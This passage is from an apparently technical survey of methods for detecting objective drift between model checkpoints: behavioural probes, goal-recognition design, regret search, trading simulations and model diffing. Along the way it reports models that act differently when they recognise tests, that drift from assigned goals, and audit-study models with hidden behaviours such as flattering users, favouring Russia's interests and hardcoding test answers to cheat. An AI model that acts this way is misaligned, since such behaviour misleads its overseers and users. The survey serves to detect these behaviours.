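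Probe scores from different checkpoints are hard to compare because how often a model recognizes a test can change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Suppose a model makes the intended choice 95 percent of the time when it recognizes a test and 60 percent of the time otherwise. If recognition rises from 20 to 80 percent, its probe score rises from 67 to 88 percent, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. The rise in recognition could also hide a decline in that behaviour.

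Testers can measure how well each checkpoint recognizes the probes and report this alongside its choices. Li and colleagues warn that a fixed set of questions can underestimate this ability by up to 0.08 AUROC in some models, so the questions may need adjusting for each model. Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use, which makes them harder to recognize but gives testers less control over which goals the probes distinguish.

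### Changes that the developers intended

Sometimes an update is meant to change the agent's goal. If the game's designers decided that the agent should prefer gems to coins, a sharp fall in coin choices would be a success. The change in goal would still be objective drift under the definition used here, and good probes should detect it.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* treats revising priorities as an ability a continual learner should have. It describes CORe3, a method in which an agent takes on objectives one after another and keeps pursuing the earlier ones after their reward signals stop. The experimenters specify a weight for each objective and test the agent under different weights. Because the weights are explicit, a tester can work out in advance what the agent ought to choose.

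Most updates come without such weights, but the developers can still write down beforehand which probe results should change and in which direction. After the gem update, the agent should choose a gem over a coin more often, while its choices between a coin and the wall should stay the same. If the agent also starts to run past coins when there is no gem in the level, the update has changed more than the developers intended.

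After the team approves the new behaviour, the gem probes need a new baseline, but the coin-and-wall probes should keep the old one. If every approved update reset the baseline for all the probes, the fixed baseline would become a rolling one, and a loss of 2 points per update would again go unnoticed.

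## Environments chosen to separate one goal from another

A tester can calculate revealing levels or search for them automatically instead of writing them by hand. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as tracking people's movements or training more reliable agents, but a tester could use them to compare an agent before and after an update.

### How long a goal can stay unclear

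Passengers who cross an airport hall towards different gates may follow the same route for a while. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked how to arrange such a space so that each person's destination becomes clear as early as possible. They call a path non-distinctive if it could be the start of a best route to two or more of the possible goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment, or wcd, is the length of its longest non-distinctive path:

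wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive paths π

where |π| is the number of steps in π. Once an agent has taken more steps than this, an observer knows its goal, provided that the agent follows a best route and its goal is on the observer's list.

In a small grid much like their airport example, an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row. Both goals are four rows up, with goal A two columns to the left and goal B two columns to the right. Every shortest route to either goal takes six steps, and the agent can take the upward and sideways steps in any order. It can take all four upward steps without revealing its goal, but the first sideways step reveals it, so the wcd is 4.

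If the designer puts a wall directly above the start, the agent's first step must be left or right, so the wcd falls to 0. Both goals are still six steps away, but only 5 of the 15 shortest routes to each remain.

In the original coin levels, the best route to the coin is also the best route to the wall, so no part of the route shows which one the agent is pursuing. These levels hide the agent's goal by accident, but *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes designs that hide goals on purpose, an aim it calls goal privacy.

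A low wcd also makes a test more efficient. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge beyond four pits, and the agent falls into each pit 5 percent of the time. It reaches the ledge in only 81 percent of episodes (0.95⁴). If the ledge came before the pits, nearly every episode would include a choice.

Large environments have too many routes to check one by one, so Keren and colleagues turn the calculation into an ordinary planning problem. Two imaginary agents, one for each goal, start together and get a small discount on every step they take together. A planning program finds the joint plan with the fewest total steps after the discount, and the wcd is the number of steps the agents share before they separate. The discount has to be too small to justify a detour. In the grid, a discount of less than 1/6 per step saves less than 4/6 of a step over four shared steps, while a detour adds at least one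 step. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

A second program looks for moves to block without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. Within 30 minutes per problem, it found an improvement in 9 to 47 percent of problems, depending on the type. A tester could probably do better, because a probe doesn't have to keep the agent's routes short.

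The method assumes that the agent acts optimally, that every action has a predictable result, and that both agent and observer see everything. A trained agent makes mistakes, so a single wrong turn is weak evidence about its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the calculation to two special kinds of imperfect agent, but the tester still has to list the possible goals in advance.

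### What an observer can learn by choosing the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need such a list, because it tries to infer how much the agent values every state. Amin and Singh studied how much of the ambiguity about rewards an observer can remove by choosing the environments.

Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards remains in every environment, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, doesn't change the agent's choices. The observer also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. An observer who assumes that the agent cares about something, and who can set the environment's rules freely, can make the rest of the ambiguity as small as desired.

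The procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. It then offers a choice between another state and a gamble that yields either the best state or the worst. Suppose the best state is holding a coin, worth 1, and the worst is an empty corner, worth 0. If the agent prefers touching the wall to a 50 percent chance of the coin, the wall is worth at least 0.5. If it prefers a 75 percent chance of the coin to the wall, the wall is worth at most 0.75. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01. One environment can offer these choices in many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

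Values measured at two checkpoints would show how far an objective had drifted. If the wall's value rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the agent would still choose a coin over the wall when both were equally close, but it would choose the wall more often when the coin was far away.

The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so the agent has to understand each new set of rules. A trained network may not know that a strange door leads to a coin three times out of four, and if it ignores the door, the tester learns nothing about its values. Changes the agent can see, such as new walls in a maze, are more practical. In one example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest route to square x, so its route doesn't show whether it also values square y. Moving the walls reveals that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

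They tested this more limited approach on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake in the estimated reward of any square. With one maze, even the best of many attempts had an error above 5. A greedy method chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, whatever the agent did. After 25 mazes, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

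*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also lets the observer add known rewards to the agent's own, which provides a unit of measurement. If adding a bonus of 0.6 for reaching the wall makes the agent indifferent between the wall and the coin, the coin is worth 0.6 more to it than the wall. Only a constant added to every state's reward then stays hidden. This method might work for a language model that can read an offer of a bonus, but a frozen game-playing network won't respond to one, and retraining it to do so could change its goal.

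Bonuses also can't separate the values of two things that always occur together. In the original coin levels, the agent touches the wall exactly as often as it gets the coin, whatever policy it follows. By Amin and colleagues' argument, bonuses could reveal the combined value of the coin and the wall, but not how much each contributes.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for agents that sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones more often. An observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it either in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, which set how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A tester can't easily change the discount factor of a trained network, so different environments are the practical option.

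### Searching for levels with high regret

To choose training levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues search automatically for high regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return on the intended goal:

G(π; θ) = max V_U(π′; θ) − V_U(π; θ)

An agent that seeks the wall instead of the coin has high regret under the intended reward U on levels where the coin is away from the wall. A search for high-regret levels can therefore find these levels even if nobody has thought of the wall as a rival goal. The agent then trains on them, and the search continues.

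Their Theorem 2 gives the guarantee that ordinary training lacks. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V_U(π; deployment) ≥ max V_U(π′; deployment) − ε

for any mix of levels in deployment. The proof is short. The deployment levels are one of the mixes that the search could have chosen, so the policy's regret on them can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can play each level perfectly. With ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 in deployment, whereas the earlier example of ordinary training allowed a loss of more than 0.72 with the same tolerance. The guarantee covers only levels within the space being searched, and it can be weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters.

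The experiments used three kinds of 13-by-13 maze. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key makes sense, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

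With levels drawn at random, agents learned the intended goal only if at least about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the proxy in the corner and key mazes, or about 1 percent in the dish mazes. The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. The agent's view of the dish mazes repeated the dish's position six times, and without this repetition even ordinary training was fairly robust. When distinguishing levels were very rare in the dish mazes, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the search methods did in 200 million.

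In the corner mazes, every search method succeeded when 1 percent of levels distinguished one goal from another. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best possible return on each, succeeded in all three environments at every percentage tested, down to 0.001 percent. When none of the original levels distinguished the goals, a search could still succeed if its edits could create levels that did, for example by moving the cheese.

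Knowing the best possible return made a large difference. A more realistic version of the search estimated that return from the highest one the agent had achieved on the level, and it did worse than ordinary training in the key mazes. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the search probably underestimated the agent's regret there.

### Turning the search into a test

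A tester could freeze the agent and run only the search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels if and only if its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. When the agent sees the whole level, that minimum is zero, so a single level with regret above ε shows a failure. Finding no such level is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one, as the weaker methods did when distinguishing levels were rare. As with probes, a positive control would show whether the search can find a known fault.

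The search should select levels for high regret rather than low scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected for low scores in the corner mazes, in most runs about 80 percent of the levels the search kept were impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These levels have zero regret, because no policy could have done better.

High regret can still come from a lack of skill, so the researchers also scored their agents by the proxy goals. The agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, so they were capable but pursuing the wrong goal.

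To look for drift, a tester could search for levels on which the earlier checkpoint does better than the later one:

V_U(earlier; θ) − V_U(later; θ)

This avoids having to estimate the best possible return, and it ignores faults that both checkpoints share. But it would miss a change from "reach the wall" to "move right" if both checkpoints left the coin behind. The tester could instead search for any difference in behaviour, but would then have to sort through many harmless changes of route.

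Except for that last option, these searches need a score for the intended goal that can be trusted in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume they have one, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. The score is easy to define for the coin game, because the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, but much harder to define for a chat assistant. If it were based on users' ratings, as one of the reward signals was in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, the search would find conversations in which honest criticism annoyed users and count them as failures.

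### Trading simulations for language-model agents

For language-model agents, a tester can set goals against each other by changing the messages that an agent receives, as Arike and colleagues did in their trading simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a study from March 2026, runs the same simulation on newer models and measures drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks for the assigned goal − money in stocks for the rival goal) / total budget

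If the model has invested the whole budget, this measure equals the share in the rival's stocks, so a 70/30 split gives 0.3. Unlike the cumulative measure of Arike and colleagues, it uses only current holdings, so it can return to zero if the model corrects its course.

The researchers told eight model versions to maximize profit for 30 steps while messages pressed them to cut emissions. All except GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. The other models then took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

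Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. In another experiment, models maximized profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch goals, which suggests that a model's earlier actions in a session can outweigh its current instructions.

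The study also tested models in a simulated emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but they came under pressure from patient deaths and administrators' messages to treat the sickest first. The study measured drift as the proportion of patient pairs that a model ordered contrary to its instructions. The effect of taking over a drifted session depended heavily on the environment, so results from the trading environment may not apply to others. High drift is not always a fault, because a model that drifts in the emergency room may be acting more ethically than one that follows its instructions.

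### Running the simulation before and after an update

Both studies measure drift within a session, not objective drift. To test for objective drift, a researcher could run the checkpoints from before and after an update in fresh sessions, with the same instructions, stocks and messages. The researcher should also run each checkpoint without pressure, to check whether it can still pick the right stocks, and with the two goals swapped. The table gives invented drift scores for some possible results.

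| | Low emissions assigned, no pressure | Low emissions assigned, pressure for profit | Profit assigned, pressure for low emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After: stronger preference for profit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| After: more easily swayed | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After: unable to use emissions data | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The researcher could not tell these changes apart using only the middle column. Comparing all three columns lets the researcher identify a preference for profit, because that preference makes the model worse at one assignment and slightly better at the other.

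The software around the model has to stay the same too. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), an agent played puzzle games with a program that stored its plan. Without the stored plan, the same model went from abandoning its goal 0 percent of the time to 100 percent. The evidence is thin, because only two runs without the plan were usable and the agent completed no levels in the study, but it shows how a software change could be mistaken for the effect of a model update.

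The standard simulation may also be too easy to reveal a change. If two checkpoints both score zero for drift, one may still be much closer to drifting than the other. The test would be harder if both had to continue the same recorded session, one in which a model had already drifted. Results in *Inherited Goal Drift* often varied between runs of the same model, and most of its trading experiments had only ten runs, so a comparison of checkpoints would probably need many more.

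## Comparing a model's internals before and after an update

A tester who can't think of the right test may still find a clue inside the network. The coin-seeker and the wall-seeker get the same old-task scores, but their weights must differ somewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, argues that safety measures based on behaviour can miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

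No current method can determine a large network's goal from its weights alone. Comparing two checkpoints, known as model diffing, is easier because the tester can ignore whatever the update didn't change. Fine-tuning also tends to leave a model close to its earlier version, so the tester can compare the two activation by activation. However, every update changes the weights, so there will always be differences, and most of them have nothing to do with goals.

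### A goal located inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) located part of an agent's goal inside its network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, depending partly on how near the cheese was. Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

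About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the values in them with values recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

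Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage of the network often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. But moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the agent was choosing where to go. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. The subtraction often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so the agent may have stopped detecting the cheese rather than stopped seeking it.

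Mini and colleagues examined agents that had finished training, but a tester could also run the replacement test on checkpoints from before and after an update. Suppose that replacing the values of the 11 channels changed the agent's move in 40 percent of cases before the update but only 12 percent after it, even though the channels still marked the cheese. Either the cheese would now matter less to the agent's choices, or other channels would have taken over the same role, and probes could then show which had happened.

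*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that a language-model agent's distance from its goal and its planned moves can also be decoded from its activations. As with linear probes for forgotten knowledge, decoding this information shows that it is present but not that the agent acts on it.

### Reading the average change

Nobody can pick out a language model's goals by looking at its activations, so researchers use automatic methods. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run a model from before fine-tuning and one from after it on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a layer in the middle of the network, for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they calculate

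d = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Averaging the differences across texts isolates the change common to all of them. If each difference is a fixed shift plus a part that varies independently from text to text, averaging over 10,000 texts makes the varying part about 100 times smaller and leaves the fixed shift unchanged.

The next step is to make d readable. One way is to list the tokens it makes more likely. Another is steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, to exaggerate the shift. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

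An investigator agent built on GPT-5 received the token lists and steered answers, and could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad training objective for 91 percent of 33 fine-tuned models. The best investigator without the lists and steered answers identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The first investigator identified the details well enough to earn at least 4 points out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models, and the second for 1 percent.

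The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the updated model with a much earlier checkpoint, from before the model had learned to chat. A team that compares every update with a fixed baseline, as recommended for probes, might therefore still be able to read the traces of the latest update.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' logits instead, which are the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. For a token v after a piece of text x, the change is

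Δ(v, x) = logit of v after fine-tuning − logit of v before

At each position in the text, the method lists the K tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists. For the cat-loving model, "cats" ranked first, appearing in 11.7 percent of the lists.

Logits can reveal changes that don't show up in a model's answers. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it, but the token's logit rises by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) relative to the others.

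Both methods work best for changes that show up on almost any text. The choice of text limits what they can find, just as the choice of levels limits what a test can find. A new response to coins on ledges, for example, might not show up on levels without ledges. Kocher and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. On English web text, their method found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. On multilingual text, it also found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and on school mathematics problems it found "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities.

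### Why narrow fine-tuning flatters these methods

A model trained only on examples about one topic can reduce its error by always favoring that topic. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along d to their values before fine-tuning. This raised error on the fine-tuning data but lowered it on unrelated text in two of three models, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

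More varied training leaves a weaker trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace substantially. When the two kinds of text were mixed equally, none of the investigators averaged more than 2 points out of 5. Training a model to chat, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

Diff Mining works better under such dilution. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, with unrelated text ranging from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning text, and its investigator also scored higher. But this comparison used one small model trained on false facts about baking. It also used the version of the activation method that Minder and colleagues had found weaker, so the advantage over the best version may be smaller.

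Continual learners often train on one task at a time, which resembles narrow fine-tuning, so their updates may leave readable traces in the model's internals. Replay protects old-task scores by mixing old examples into each update, but this may also make the update harder to interpret.

### Tests on less convenient models

Developers worry most about changes that nobody planned. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for such side effects in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help, and calculated

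shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

for each of 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained an adapter, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own shift. Their version processes the original network's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs.

The table shows how often different methods correctly classified a model as safer, unchanged or riskier. The adapter's training included none of these models and none of the "new" categories.

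| Method | Qwen3, familiar categories | Qwen3, new categories | Gemma 3, familiar categories | Gemma 3, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common training label | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Ask the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Train a classifier on its activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Use the new adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

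Without the adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. With it, they did 0.9 to 8.0 points better than always guessing the most common label. The simple classifier remained competitive, and on average it judged new categories better than the adapter did in models that both had trained on.

These results come from realistic fine-tunes, but they concern harmful compliance rather than goals, and the correct labels came from ordinary behavioural tests. To train an adapter to report changed goals, researchers would first need many models whose goals they had measured with probes.

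Identifying a model's fault is harder when the model does not disclose it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included a correct one in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second language model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue, and had no access to the target model's internals.

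White-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, which had been trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour. The tools made almost no difference on a comparable group trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models that were hardest to question.

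Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A white-box tool picked up activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. The investigator also wasted time on false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

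None of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* compared a model with its earlier version, so we don't know how well model diffing would have worked there. The results do show that a tool should be judged by whether it helps an investigator reach the right answer, since relevant evidence alone may not be enough. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to find than faults that arise more diffusely.

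### A training topic is not a goal

Model diffing mostly reveals what a model was trained on. A continual-learning team usually has that information already, but doesn't know how the training changed the model's choices in other situations.

The 91 percent success rate mainly measures how often the investigator recognized the training material. For the models trained on harmful advice, the investigator passed if it identified either the topic, such as medicine, or that the advice was bad. A model trained on good medical advice might produce many of the same medical tokens.

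Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show why a control model matters. They compared several methods, none of which worked in every case, on models with a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts but with normal answers. One method ranked the cue near the top for some of the models, but ranked it just as highly for the control, because it was finding words from the training prompts whether or not they triggered anything. Without the control, this result would have looked like a successful detection.

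A continual-learning team can use the same control here as for probes, which is a copy of the model trained with the suspect data replaced. Only differences absent from that copy point to the suspect data.

Knowing a training topic can still help a tester decide what to ask. If comparing checkpoints had turned up words for fish in the GPT-4o model trained on poisonous recipes, a tester might have thought to ask the sea-themed questions that exposed its changed behaviour. The evidence of that change would still have come from the model's answers.

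### Finding directions that change behaviour

To show that an internal difference matters, researchers have to alter it and see what the model does. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, do this with an improved version of an existing tool. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions in activation space, called latents, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. It uses one list of strengths, z, for both checkpoints but separate directions for each:

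activation before ≈ W(before) × z

activation after ≈ W(after) × z

A latent that matters only after fine-tuning has a long direction in W(after) and a short one in W(before).

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they gain little by describing them. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation of squared length 1,000 by a vector of squared length 1. A crosscoder that ignores the change has an error of only about 0.1 percent on the new activation. Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a second penalty for failing to describe the difference itself:

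delta loss = ‖(activation after − activation before) − (W(after) − W(before)) × z*‖²

where z* includes only latents reserved for differences. A crosscoder that ignored the change would now miss everything this penalty measures.

The researchers steered both checkpoints with the three latents that differed most between them. In all ten fine-tuned models, at least one of these latents affected the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. The best older crosscoder produced such a latent in six. In one case, fine-tuning had taught a model that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. The original model correctly rejected this claim but accepted it when steered along the latent. For models trained on harmful advice, steering also produced misaligned answers in the original model. Steering in the opposite direction reduced such answers in the fine-tuned model, though the effect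 was weaker.

The effects were sometimes less specific. For the model fine-tuned to prefer cats, steering the original model towards the new preference made it talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. All ten models were also narrow fine-tunes.

Crosscoders can produce misleading differences between models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a toy example in which an apparent difference between shared and model-specific latents appeared or disappeared depending on the size of the dictionary and the number of true factors. Kassem and colleagues checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model, and found no latents that clearly belonged to only one. This was an easy test because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare the original model with a copy trained on harmless data for as long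 as the updated model was trained.

### Steering followed by a probe

The missing step for objective drift is to steer an agent along an internal difference and then measure its choices with probes. The tester first runs probes and capability controls on both checkpoints, then uses levels outside the probe set to find a direction that distinguishes their activations. The tester adds this direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations and reruns the tests. In the later checkpoint, the tester resets the activations along the direction to their earlier values, as Minder and colleagues did, and reruns the tests. Repeating these steps with a direction from a control update shows whether any similar disturbance would have had the same effect.

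The table gives invented results for the coin agent, on 100 levels of each kind.

| Agent | Coin first on ledge levels | Control levels passed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 95 | 97 |
| Earlier checkpoint, direction added | 22 | 95 |
| Earlier checkpoint, control direction added | 93 | 96 |
| Later checkpoint | 10 | 96 |
| Later checkpoint, direction reset | 84 | 95 |

Adding the direction makes the earlier agent leave most of the coins, and resetting it makes the later agent collect most of them again. The agent passes the control levels in every row, so lost skill doesn't explain the change.

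The direction could also stop the agent from detecting coins, as may have happened with the cheese. To check, the tester can try to decode the coin's position from later layers while steering. If that still works, the direction more likely affects how the agent uses the position. The tester would still need the earlier probes that separate a changed goal from a changed belief.

The most useful result would be a direction found using only old levels that predicted a changed choice on new ones. The agent's activations on the old levels would then contain evidence of drift even though its scores there had not changed. Such a direction may not exist for every kind of drift. For example, if the update affected only the agent's response to ledges, the tester would have to include ledges in the comparison to detect the drift.

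Brown and Young's maze agents would be good subjects because they trained on two goals in a known order, and tests of their preferences between pairs of objects already exist. A tester could use mazes with one object to find an internal direction, add it to the first-stage agent, and see whether its choices between two objects became more like the second-stage agent's. No known study has done this.

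A negative result would be hard to interpret. The cheese-seeking agent tracked its goal in at least 11 channels and probably elsewhere, so resetting one direction could leave enough of the others intact to preserve the new behaviour.
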